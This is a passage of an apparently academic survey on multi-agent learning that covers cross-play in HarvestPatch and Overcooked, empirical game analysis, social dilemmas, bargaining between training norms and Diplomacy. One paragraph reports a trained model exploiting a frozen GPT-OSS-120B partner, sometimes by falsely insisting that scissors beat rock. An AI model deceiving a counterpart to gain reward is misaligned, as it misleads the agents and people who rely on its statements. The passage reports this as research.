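Narrow agents may tag other players with the beam more often or more accurately. A player hit ten times would be out of the game for up to 500 of the 1,000 steps, which could explain why a broad agent does so badly among five narrow partners. In one of Perolat and colleagues' experiments, only one of twelve agents could tag. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably and earned more than they did.

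Tagging can also protect the apples, because it leaves fewer players picking at any moment. When all of Perolat and colleagues' agents could tag, they eventually fought more and harvested more sustainably. So it is hard to predict from tagging alone which kind of group should collect more apples. More than one of these explanations may be true.

### Records that would decide between them

McKee and colleagues' tables show how many apples the focal agent collected but include no data on the patches, the tags or the partners' returns. With that missing data, a researcher could take five agents trained on many environments and compare what happens when the sixth player is an agent trained on few environments with what happens when it is another agent trained on many.

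| Explanation | Apples left in each patch | Tags | Partners' returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited restraint | Broad agents pass up last apples within reach, and the narrow agent eats them | Few, or equally common in both matches | Fall when the narrow agent joins |
| Inefficient partners | Broad agents eat last apples when they find them, but arrive late or miss whole patches | Few, or equally common in both matches | Fall less, as the narrow agent takes apples they would have missed |
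| Tagging | Depends on who is out of play | Narrow agents hit others far more often | Fall with the time partners spend out of play |

Restrained and slow agents both leave apples on the trees, so counting apples can't distinguish them. A better test of restraint is what an agent does when it could reach the last apple in a patch. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, had already measured this in HarvestPatch. Their abstention score is 1 if an agent eats no last apples before the final step, and is lower the more last apples the agent eats and the earlier it eats them. They also measured how far an agent stayed from the others, since players who spread out are less likely to empty a patch together.

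Both measures were higher in agents trained to value other players' rewards more, which suggests that the measures capture restraint. The tagging results from 2020 are less useful because the beam in that version took 50 points from its target and 1 from the shooter. Under those rules, selfish agents soon learned not to punish one another, while agents under the later rules had less reason to stop punishing.

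Switching off the beam for the same frozen agents would also show how much of the asymmetry depends on tagging. Replacing the narrow agent with a simple program that always walks to the nearest apple would show whether its high score requires any skill. If the program scored just as high among broad partners, the partners' behavior would explain the score.

The partners' returns would also show how an established group performs when a newcomer joins. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) tests agents separately on new surroundings and new co-players. In the co-player tests, the agents under test are sometimes the minority ("visitor" configurations) and sometimes the majority ("resident" configurations), whereas HarvestPatch's focal agent is always a visitor.

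### Many kitchens, one partner

In later work on Overcooked, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on many kitchen layouts can replace training with many partners. Their paper, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, introduces Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), which trains agents in self-play on layouts from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them. They compared CEC with three methods that train on a single layout: ordinary self-play; Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which trains an agent with a pool of partners saved at different stages of their learning; and E3T, which makes the training partner partly random.

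For example, in one small game, two players must enter different goal squares. Self-play agents settle on a convention, such as the first player always going up, which may fail with agents from other training runs. FCP agents learn to respond to either choice but cannot adapt if the goals move. CEC agents trained on random positions that excluded the standard arrangement. When tested in that arrangement with new partners, they scored 0.931, where perfect play earns about 0.955.

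In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues trained six seeds per method, each for three billion steps, and tested them on the five kitchens that most earlier studies use. CEC had the best average cross-play score of the four methods, although it was the only one that had not trained on those kitchens. On 100 new kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero. Further training on one of the five standard kitchens improved CEC's scores there but lowered them on the new ones, which resembles the trade-off that McKee and colleagues found on training levels.

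Good cross-play between seeds could also mean that every CEC run had settled on the same convention. Jha and colleagues therefore paired agents from different methods, and CEC agents worked about as well with agents trained by other methods as the population-based agents did. In one kitchen, some self-play agents always circled clockwise and others anticlockwise. The two kinds got in each other's way, but a CEC agent could work with either.

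Jha and colleagues also tested the agents with 80 people in the two hardest kitchens. CEC scored higher with them than FCP but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. People still rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it bumped into them least often. The researchers suggest that CEC may lose some points by making way for people who are following a poor plan.

### Conventions that survive a change of map

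Training on many maps doesn't remove every convention. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested CEC agents in a game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. The agents coped well when the goals moved, but they scored clearly lower with partners from other runs than with partners from their own. A rule for choosing a goal could work on every map and still differ between runs, much as some Hanabi codes still work after the colours are reshuffled. In Overcooked, CEC agents also differed in which way they circled a kitchen.

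Zhang and colleagues used these disagreements for training. They saved six CEC agents early, midway and late in their training, froze them, and trained a new agent with all of them across many maps. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what its partner will do. With new partners and new goal positions, it scored about twice as high as CEC. It beat CEC in cross-play on the five standard kitchens and on 100 new ones. With 73 human players, it scored higher than any other method tested.

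Jha and colleagues had tried a simpler combination. When they added E3T's random partner to CEC, the average score on the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspected that the extra noise required larger networks and longer training. Zhang and colleagues' agents did clearly worse without the prediction task, so variety in maps and partners may help only if the agent can learn to tell its partners apart.

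The choice of map and opponent also matters in competitive games, because a map may be easy against one opponent and hard against another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, a training method that favours challenging combinations of map and opponent. In laser tag matches between all pairings of ten seeds per method on 13 human-designed levels, MAESTRO had the highest average return.

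### Restraint in mixed company

The closest recent parallel to HarvestPatch uses language models. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) placed five agents in an orchard where picked apples regrow much as they do in HarvestPatch. The agents played the same orchard five times and could carry notes between trials. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, kept the orchard alive much longer than the other models when it controlled all five agents, and it earned the most.

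When Claude held one seat and other models held the other four, that advantage disappeared. Claude's return fell to the others' level, while some of the other models earned slightly more than they had in groups of their own model. The mixed group emptied the orchard about as quickly as groups of the other models did, and Claude gave up leaving apples to regrow, writing in its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." This is evidence against concluding from the scores that Claude harvests no better than the others, or that they exploited its restraint throughout.

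In a second game, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Claude kept cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped. The mixed group collected more apples than any single-model group except Claude's, but Claude's return was far lower than when it played with copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. Guo and colleagues used only three seeds, so small differences between models mean little. But they also recorded cleaning, orchard lifetime and notes, so readers can distinguish a cooperator that others exploited from a model that stopped cooperating, which they can't do from HarvestPatch's table of scores.

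## Treating the table as a game between training methods

In HarvestPatch, the average scores of narrowly and broadly trained agents were ordered like the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although no agent chose between two moves called "cooperate" and "defect". The comparison makes sense if the players are two developers who each pick a training method, enter an agent trained that way and collect its score. The cross-play table then lists the payoffs of a much smaller game, in which the training methods are the strategies. Researchers call this an empirical game because they measure its payoffs by simulation.

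Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, trace the approach to around 2000, when researchers simulated a few bidding strategies in markets too complicated to solve on paper. They distinguish the empirical game, whose payoffs are estimates, from the underlying game, which has exact payoffs and allows far more strategies.

### Best responses in the invented table

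The best response to a population is the row with the highest payoff in that population's column. Greedy is the best response to a Restrained partner, earning 10. With a Greedy partner, Greedy and Reciprocal tie at 3, and with a Reciprocal partner, Restrained and Reciprocal tie at 8.

Reciprocal with itself is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player randomises and neither can gain by switching alone. Each player earns 8, and one who switches alone would get 8 by switching to Restrained or 4 by switching to Greedy. Restrained with itself is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to Greedy raises their payoff from 8 to 10. Greedy with itself is also an equilibrium, but each player earns only 3.

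Wellman and colleagues define a player's regret as the most it could gain if it alone switched training methods. Regret is 2 for a pair of Restrained agents and 0 for a pair of Reciprocal ones. When payoffs are noisy, a researcher can accept a pair as an approximate equilibrium if its regret is below some small amount.

Because Restrained and Reciprocal tie, the good equilibrium is less secure than it looks. Suppose a share p of the possible partners is Reciprocal and the rest are Restrained. Both kinds earn 8 on average, while a Greedy newcomer earns 10 − 6p, so Greedy does better once p falls below one third. Until a Greedy agent appears, developers can drift from Reciprocal to Restrained without lowering their payoff.

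### The social dilemma inequalities

Leibo and colleagues use four payoffs to test whether a two-strategy game is a social dilemma:

- R (reward) is what each player earns when both cooperate.
- P (punishment) is what each earns when both defect.
- S (sucker) is what a cooperator earns with a defector.
- T (temptation) is what a defector earns with a cooperator.

The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one of two motives for defecting, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The condition 2R > T + S excludes games in which two players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Greed and fear together make a Prisoner's Dilemma, greed alone makes Chicken, and fear alone makes a Stag Hunt.

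The Restrained and Greedy cells of the invented table meet every condition, with R = 8, P = 3, S = 2 and T = 10. In a game with many steps, these payoffs depend on which policies a researcher assigns to the two roles. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes such a dilemma as "not assumed but measured".

### Apples and wolves

Leibo and colleagues studied agents in two games in 2017. In their version of Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player for a set time, which earns no reward in itself but leaves the apples to the shooter. The researchers varied how quickly apples returned and how long a removed player stayed out, and trained agents for 40 million steps at each setting. Agents used the beam often when apples were scarce and removals were long, and less when apples were plentiful and removals were short.

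Agents trained where apples were plentiful became the cooperators, and those trained where apples were scarce became the defectors. Leibo and colleagues drew policies from the two sets, played them against each other, and averaged the rewards until the four payoffs settled. They repeated this for each setting of the game, producing a two-by-two payoff matrix each time. Some matrices were not dilemmas, but most of those that were dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Agents had reason to defect out of both greed, because tagging a rival removed it and left them every apple, and fear of being removed themselves. Two defectors tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a cooperator facing a defector never does.

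In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set radius earns a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that radius. The cooperators were trained with a large radius and a large group bonus, and the defectors with small values of each. All three classic dilemmas appeared among the payoff matrices.

The sucker's payoff, which a peaceful agent earns against an aggressive one, may be low partly because agents trained where resources are plentiful have seldom faced aggressive rivals. A peaceful agent with practice at dodging the beam might earn more, which would reduce the measured fear.

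### Hunting a stag on a grid

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, repeated the procedure in a game designed as a Stag Hunt. Two agents move on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Each earns 25 if they reach the stag together, 2 for reaching a plant, and −1 for reaching the stag alone. The researchers built eight variants with different amounts of randomness. In three of them, all with a randomly moving stag, the agents learned to go almost exclusively for the plants.

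Those foragers served as defectors. To obtain cooperators, Yasir and colleagues first trained agents with no reward for plants, then restored that reward and trained them further. The table shows the first player's average payoffs over 5,000 games in each of the three variants. The last column, calculated from these payoffs, gives the probability of meeting a cooperator above which cooperating yields a higher average payoff than defecting.

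| Starting positions | R | S | T | P | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and stag fixed | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Agents random, stag fixed | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 14% |
| Agents and stag random | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 19% |

All three are Stag Hunts, with fear but no greed. R is well below 25, so even two "cooperators" often fail to catch the stag together.

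By the usual test, mutual hunting is the risk-dominant, or safer, equilibrium in every row, because hunting has a clearly higher expected payoff against a partner equally likely to hunt or forage. Yasir and colleagues instead describe mutual foraging as risk-dominant. The payoffs therefore don't explain why ordinary training led to foraging, and longer training with other settings didn't change the result. Two untrained agents probably corner a wandering stag together so rarely that they have little chance to learn its value.

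### More than two players

Four numbers are not enough for a larger group, because the payoff from defecting depends on how many others cooperate. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents Schelling diagrams for nine games. A Schelling diagram plots the average payoffs of a cooperating agent and a defecting agent, as separate lines, against the number of co-players that cooperate. It shows fear if defecting has the higher payoff when few co-players cooperate, and greed if defecting has the higher payoff when many do.

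Their cooperators were trained on the group's total reward and their defectors on their individual reward, so the labels come from the training objective. In a river-cleaning game, the diagram showed greed, because apples grow once three agents clean, and a defector can then eat without cleaning. Three orchard games showed fear instead. An agent surrounded by cooperators did better by cooperating, because a defector ate the last apples in the patches and so ruined its own later harvest as well as the others'. But in HarvestPatch, the narrowly trained newcomer did best among broadly trained partners, which is the pattern of greed. HarvestPatch and the orchard games have similar regrowth rules, but their maps and trained policies differ.

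Guo and colleagues apply the same approach to games with hidden rules in OpenSocialJax, the later collection with the language-model orchard. They check the dilemma conditions separately for each hidden set of rules, because changing the rules can change the incentives.

### Three methods for shaping a partner

The agents described earlier that influence a partner's learning provide a real table with no obvious cooperator or defector. Khan and colleagues trained Shaper, Good Shepherd (GS) and M-FOS against simple learners, then matched them with one another. In the game they used, players on a grid collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact. Each player's coins set its probability of cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. No agent updates its weights during these matches, although Shaper and M-FOS can adapt through memory. Each cell gives the focal agent's reward per episode,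 with the standard deviation over five seeds.

| Focal agent / partner | Shaper | GS | M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 16.48 ± 0.88 | 28.61 ± 1.82 | 7.32 ± 0.34 |
| GS | 20.23 ± 1.27 | 0 ± 0 | 1.91 ± 0.27 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 ± 0.36 | 1.35 ± 0.28 | 16.25 ± 0.95 |

Shaper has the highest row average, 17.5 against about 7.5 for each of the others. But it is not an equilibrium for both developers to enter Shaper, because either could raise its payoff from 16.48 to 20.23 by switching to GS. Shaper is the best response to GS, so it is an equilibrium for either developer to enter GS and the other to enter Shaper. The other pure equilibrium is for both to enter M-FOS, since a developer that switched to Shaper would lower its payoff from 16.25 to 7.32.

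Shaper and GS earn a combined 48.84, much more than two Shapers (32.96) or two M-FOS agents (32.50). But each developer would rather be the one with Shaper, a conflict familiar from bargaining games, and if both choose GS they earn nothing. If they can't agree on who gets Shaper, each can choose at random, with an 88% chance of Shaper and a 12% chance of GS. This is also an equilibrium, and it earns each developer about 17.9.

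Shaper paired with itself fails as an equilibrium only if the difference between 20.23 and 16.48 is real. If the five seeds are separate training runs and the two cells are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.69, so a gap of 3.75 is unlikely to be noise. If the seeds only vary the matches between the same trained agents, the standard error doesn't include how much the result would change if Shaper were trained again. The M-FOS equilibrium depends on a wider gap, but the same uncertainty about the seeds applies.

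### The invented pattern in language models

A newer experiment with language models shows the same pattern as the invented table. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained a small model on a game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide coins worth 10 each to one player and 1 to the other. Each player has a private clue about who values the coins more. They exchange messages, then propose at the same time how many coins to take. Over many rounds, both earn the most if they tell the truth and let the player with the higher value take all the coins.

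The table presents average rewards per round as the payoffs of an empirical game in which each player chooses one of three training methods. Selfish agents are trained on their own reward, and summed-reward agents on the pair's total. The third method, Advantage Alignment, reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has recently done well and discourages them when it has done badly, which tends to produce reciprocity.

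| Focal agent / partner | Selfish | Summed reward | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed reward | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Two selfish agents form an equilibrium, and so do two Advantage Alignment agents. Two summed-reward agents earn the most together, but they are not an equilibrium because either player could raise its own reward slightly, from 49.9 to 50.6, by switching to a selfish agent. The switch would also cut the partner's reward to 17.5. Because the table has two equilibria, any rating method built on equilibria would also need a rule for choosing between them.

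The equilibrium at Advantage Alignment is less certain than it looks from the averages. With Advantage Alignment partners, selfish agents clearly score lower than Advantage Alignment agents, but summed-reward agents score only 4.5 points lower, about one standard error if the eight seeds of each method count as independent. Piche and colleagues also paired agents by seed number, so the diagonal cells show self-play, where familiarity may have raised scores.

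Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs turned greedy. A developer choosing a training method doesn't know which kind of run it will produce, so the payoff for that choice should be the average over all eight. For someone choosing between finished agents, each run should be a separate strategy.

### When self-play leaves a team stuck

Whether a pair is an equilibrium also depends on who counts as a player. In Xu and colleagues' team game from the first section, every member chooses 0 or 1, and self-play tends to end with everyone choosing 1. If both teams have at least one member playing 1, a team's score is its number of 1s minus the opponents'. A team that plays all 0s against all 1s instead receives a small bonus. The scores below are for teams of ten, with a bonus of 2 and opponents who all play 1.

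| Members who switch to 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's score | 0 | −1 | −5 | −9 | +2 |

In the self-play methods that Xu and colleagues analyse, each member learns separately, so switching to 0 looks like a mistake unless the other nine are likely to have switched already. They prove that learning can't reach the better equilibrium if the chance that all nine choose 0 starts below a certain level, which is about 1 in 15 with these numbers. When every member starts by choosing at random with equal odds, the chance is 1 in 512.

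An empirical game whose strategies are whole teams would reveal the weakness once it included a team of 0s, but replacing one member at a time would show no improvement.

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Fictitious Cross-Play, trains a main policy by mixing self-play with matches against its own past versions and against a second population, which learns to beat frozen past versions of the main policy. They prove that learning against a frozen opponent in this game reaches the better equilibrium from more starting points than self-play does.

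They also tested the method in a grid battle between teams of three. Agents trained by self-play stayed at the edge of the map and never advanced, since one attacker would face three opponents. Fictitious Cross-Play produced agents that waited for a chance to attack together. The researchers then trained new teams to beat each method's agents. On their measure of how exploitable each method was, where lower is better, self-play scored 28.66, the best of the other five methods 21.21, and Fictitious Cross-Play 10.62. These scores are averages over three seeds, and a stronger method for training the new teams might have found larger weaknesses.

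### Policies outside the table

An equilibrium among the tested policies may not hold once another policy is added. Suppose that a fourth population in the invented game shows restraint until the last few steps and then strips the patch. If it earned 9 with a Reciprocal partner, Reciprocal with itself would no longer be an equilibrium. But adding populations can't make Restrained with itself an equilibrium, provided that the measured gain from switching to Greedy is real, because that switch would still be available.

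Researchers can look for missing strategies by training new agents against the supposed equilibrium and adding the successful ones to the table. Lanctot and colleagues used a loop of this kind to produce the mixture-trained agents in their laser tag experiment. Piche and colleagues ran a single round, training a new agent against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to exploit the model, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. Against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, a new agent learned to cooperate. This is stronger evidence for the equilibrium than the table provides, because the new agent had trained to profit from that particular opponent. Still, a different training method might find an exploit that this one missed.

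### Labels and small matrices

The dilemma a researcher finds can depend on which policies are labeled "cooperator" and which "defector". Leibo and colleagues formally define these labels using two thresholds on a measure such as how often an agent fires its beam. Policies below the lower threshold are cooperators, those above the upper one are defectors, and those in between are neither. In the invented game, suppose that Greedy is always the defector but the threshold for cooperators moves.

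| Populations that count as cooperators | R | S | T | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained only | 8 | 2 | 10 | 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Restrained and Reciprocal, equally common | 8 | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | Stag Hunt |
| Reciprocal only | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 | No dilemma |

Quite different games can also produce the same kind of small matrix. Gathering and Wolfpack both yield Prisoner's Dilemmas, but Leibo and colleagues found that larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. In Gathering, defecting is harder to learn than cooperating, because an agent has to aim at a moving rival but can pick apples while mostly ignoring it. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. The matrix contains only the payoffs of trained policies, so it leaves out how hard each policy was to learn.

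## Cooperative agents that fail with each other

Many games have several ways to cooperate, and the players disagree about which is best. Two populations of agents can each cooperate well internally but score badly together because they divide the gains differently. This can happen even when no agent is greedy or unskilled. A researcher who sorts policies into cooperators and defectors overlooks this possibility by assuming that a game has only one way to cooperate.

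The standard example is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with unequal payoffs.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. Bach gives the higher total payoff (5 rather than 4), while Stravinsky gives equal shares. The row player prefers Bach and the column player prefers Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues call a game a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players' preferences over them conflict.

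Suppose that half of a researcher's training runs settle on Bach and half on Stravinsky. In self-play the summed payoff is 5 or 4, an average of 4.5. Two agents from randomly chosen runs both play Bach a quarter of the time, both play Stravinsky a quarter of the time, and choose differently half the time, which yields 0. Their summed payoff averages 5/4 + 4/4 + 0 = 2.25.

The proportional loss is 50%, the same as in the two-lever game with an even split, but it is harder to fix. In the lever game, the two developers could agree on the left lever, since neither cares which one it is. Here, agreeing on Bach instead of Stravinsky gives the row player's developer 2 points more and the column player's developer 1 point less, so the developers would have to bargain over which to choose.

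Row and column averages show little of the problem. If the Bach runs and the Stravinsky runs form two populations, the additive split leaves 82% of the variation in each player's payoff in the remainder, which is the part specific to the pair.

### Competing ideas of a fair outcome

A welfare function gives an outcome a single score based on both players' payoffs. It is impartial if swapping the payoffs leaves the score unchanged. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases in which developers separately train their agents on welfare functions that score different outcomes highest.

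The table shows four common welfare functions applied to a repeated version of the game, in which the players can also alternate between the composers. If they fail to agree, each player gets 0.

| Welfare function | What it favours | Choice | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The highest total | Always Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | The highest payoff for the worse-off player | Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
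| Nash | The highest product of the players' gains | Alternate | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The same fraction of each player's best possible gain | Alternate | 3, 1.5 |

If a game's two equilibria have payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function ranks the second higher, so a player who insists on it can't appeal to fairness. Symmetric games are also easier, because when the matching outcomes have payoffs (3, 2) and (2, 3), choosing between them with a fair coin that both players can see is optimal under every impartial welfare function.

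The disagreement in the unequal game depends partly on the units of reward. Doubling the column player's payoffs turns the two outcomes into (4, 2) and (2, 4), which have the same total and the same smaller payoff, so the utilitarian and egalitarian functions no longer favour either one. Both functions compare one player's points with the other's, but separately built agents may not measure reward on a common scale. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky functions don't depend on the units and select alternating in both versions. That is a reason to prefer them, but they can select different outcomes in other games, so the developers would still have to settle on one.

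### Four games and two learning methods

Stastny and colleagues compared two social dilemmas, each with one obvious way to cooperate, with two bargaining problems:

- In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation means that both players cooperate every time.
- In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2. Cooperation means taking only one's own colour.
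- Repeated Bach or Stravinsky uses the payoffs above. It offers no temptation to defect, since nobody gains from a mismatch.
- In a bargaining version of the Coin Game, both players must step onto a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can take a "disagreement coin". The total is highest if they always take cooperation coins, but one player benefits more from these. A fairer division lets the other player take a disagreement coin from time to time.

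The first learning method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), updates each agent while accounting for how the change will affect its partner's next update. It has no explicit welfare function. The second, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, trains a cooperative pair of policies to maximize a chosen welfare function, along with a policy for punishing defection. The agent plays its cooperative policy until it detects a defection, then punishes for a time.

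Some tit-for-tat agents learned to maximize total reward. Others learned to maximize

V₁ + V₂ − β × (average gap between the players' recent rewards),

where V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected total rewards and β sets the penalty for inequality. This gave two kinds of cross-play between separate runs, one in which both agents had the same welfare function and one in which they had different ones.

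### A score that accepts more than one norm

Payoffs in the four games are on different scales, and scoring every match by one welfare function would take sides in the disagreement. Stastny and colleagues therefore calculate a normalised score:

1. List the welfare functions used in the experiment.
2. Identify the payoffs that represent a complete failure to cooperate, which are (0, 0) in Bach or Stravinsky.
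3. For each welfare function w, calculate [w(match) − w(failure)] / [best possible w − w(failure)].
4. Keep the highest of these values.

The next table shows the steps for Bach or Stravinsky. To keep the arithmetic simple, the two welfare functions are the total payoff and the smaller payoff.

| Outcome | By total | By smaller payoff | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach (4, 1) | 5/5 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1 |
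| Always Stravinsky (2, 2) | 4/5 = 0.8 | 2/2 = 1 | 1 |
| Alternate (3, 1.5) | 4.5/5 = 0.9 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Clash (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the maximum gives a score of 1 to two agents that always meet at Stravinsky, because they follow a reasonable norm other than maximizing the total. If the total were the only standard, they would score 0.8, as if they had partly failed to cooperate. With the maximum, a low score means that the match went badly by every listed standard. The score still depends on which standards are listed. Alternating scores only 0.9 here, but it would score 1 if the list included the Nash function. The maximum also hides which player the outcome favored, so the players' separate payoffs should appear beside it.

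### Cooperation within a norm, failure across norms

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same welfare function and steeply when their welfare functions differed.

In a March 2021 working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues report the payoffs of tit-for-tat agents in repeated Bach or Stravinsky, averaged over 40 training runs.

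| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same run, both maximize the total | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Same run, both avoid inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Different runs, both maximize the total | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Different runs, both avoid inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Different runs, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros come only from agents that had learned the norm their developers intended. Stastny and colleagues discarded the runs that were meant to maximize the total but learned the equal outcome instead. A developer who trained once and kept the result would therefore sometimes avoid the clash by accident.

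LOLA agents from different runs clashed even though nobody had assigned them different norms. In the draft's experiment, most pairs from the same run always chose Bach, always chose Stravinsky or alternated between the two. The two players in same-run pairs received average payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34, compared with 1.30 and 0.70 in pairs from different runs. The combined payoff fell by about half, from 4.03 to 2.00, as in the invented example.

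In the bargaining Coin Game, the score also depended on which player held which norm. Tit-for-tat agents had a normalised score of only 0.12 when the first player maximized the total and the second avoided inequality, but 0.92 when the norms were swapped. The first player probably benefits more from cooperation coins. If so, a second player that avoids inequality takes disagreement coins, and a first player that maximizes the total punishes this as defection. With the norms swapped, the first player would tolerate disagreement coins, but the second would have no reason to take them. Averaging the two arrangements would give 0.52 and hide that only one of them fails.

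### Agents that can switch norms

The tit-for-tat agents fail in Bach or Stravinsky because each keeps choosing its own composer. They don't treat a partner's different choice as defection, but they have no other norm to try. In the bargaining Coin Game, they fail because they mistake actions based on a partner's different idea of fairness for defection.

Stastny and colleagues addressed both problems by giving the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one and draws again from the set if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain as a normative disagreement. Two agents that accept the same two welfare functions and draw at random after each mismatch have an even chance of matching at every draw, so on average they mismatch for only one round.

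In the pairing that scored 0.12, replacing the second player with an agent that accepted both norms raised the score to 0.69. Replacing the first player raised it to 0.91. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents had no norm in common.

This flexibility has a drawback. The 2021 draft describes a simple version in which the players announce which norms they accept, then follow one chosen at random from those they share. If they share none, they clash. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

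| Player 1 accepts (row) / player 2 accepts (column) | Total only | Equality only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Equality only | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Either | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Two flexible agents do well together, but they are not in equilibrium. Player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by accepting only the total, and player 2 can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by accepting only equality. In the lever game, by contrast, an agent loses no payoff by accepting either lever.

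Neither player gains by insisting on the norm that favours the other, so each chooses between insisting on its own norm and accepting either. This choice is a game of Chicken, in which insisting gives the highest payoff with a flexible partner but nothing if both players insist. If a share q of partners insist on their own norm, player 1's average payoff is 4(1 − q) from insisting and 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q from being flexible. Player 1 therefore does better by being flexible once q exceeds one third, and the same threshold holds for player 2.

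In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), one type of simulated player kept choosing its preferred outcome in a one-off Bach or Stravinsky game even when it earned nothing. Every learning agent eventually gave way to it, but when two of these players met, both earned 0. In a cross-play table, such a population would score worst on the diagonal and best off it.

Better training can't remove this trade-off. If player 1 comes from a pair in equilibrium at (4, 1) and player 2 from a pair in equilibrium at (2, 2), player 1 can't earn more than 2 when they play together. Otherwise, the first player in the (2, 2) pair would gain by switching to player 1's policy, and that pair would not be in equilibrium. For the same reason, player 2 can't earn more than 1. Their total is therefore at most 3, compared with 5 and 4 in their original pairs. Stastny and colleagues prove a general bound of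 this kind. An agent that does better than the bound with partners from both sides must be exploitable.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study agents that change their default policies only in ways that guarantee every player at least as good an outcome as the defaults would have produced. This could make a clash less harmful, but it relies on agents inspecting each other's workings, which separately trained neural networks generally can't do well enough.

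### One against six in Diplomacy

Incompatible ways of cooperating also occur in Diplomacy, a game whose payoffs always add up to the same amount. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. The "no-press" version allows no messages. Everyone gives orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's unit only if the support order exactly matches the move. In a drawn game, each player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. The seven scores add up to 100%, so equally good players average 14.3%.

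In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play alone and compared it with three agents that used human data. DipNet imitates human play, and SearchBot improves on a human-like policy by looking ahead. The third, listed here as "Human start", began with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play. Each cell gives the average score of one agent among six copies of another.

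| One agent (row) / six copies (column) | DipNet | SearchBot | DORA | Human start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human start | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

The diagonal is empty because seven copies of one agent must average 14.3% however they play. For the same reason, the proportional loss is not useful here, as in chess.

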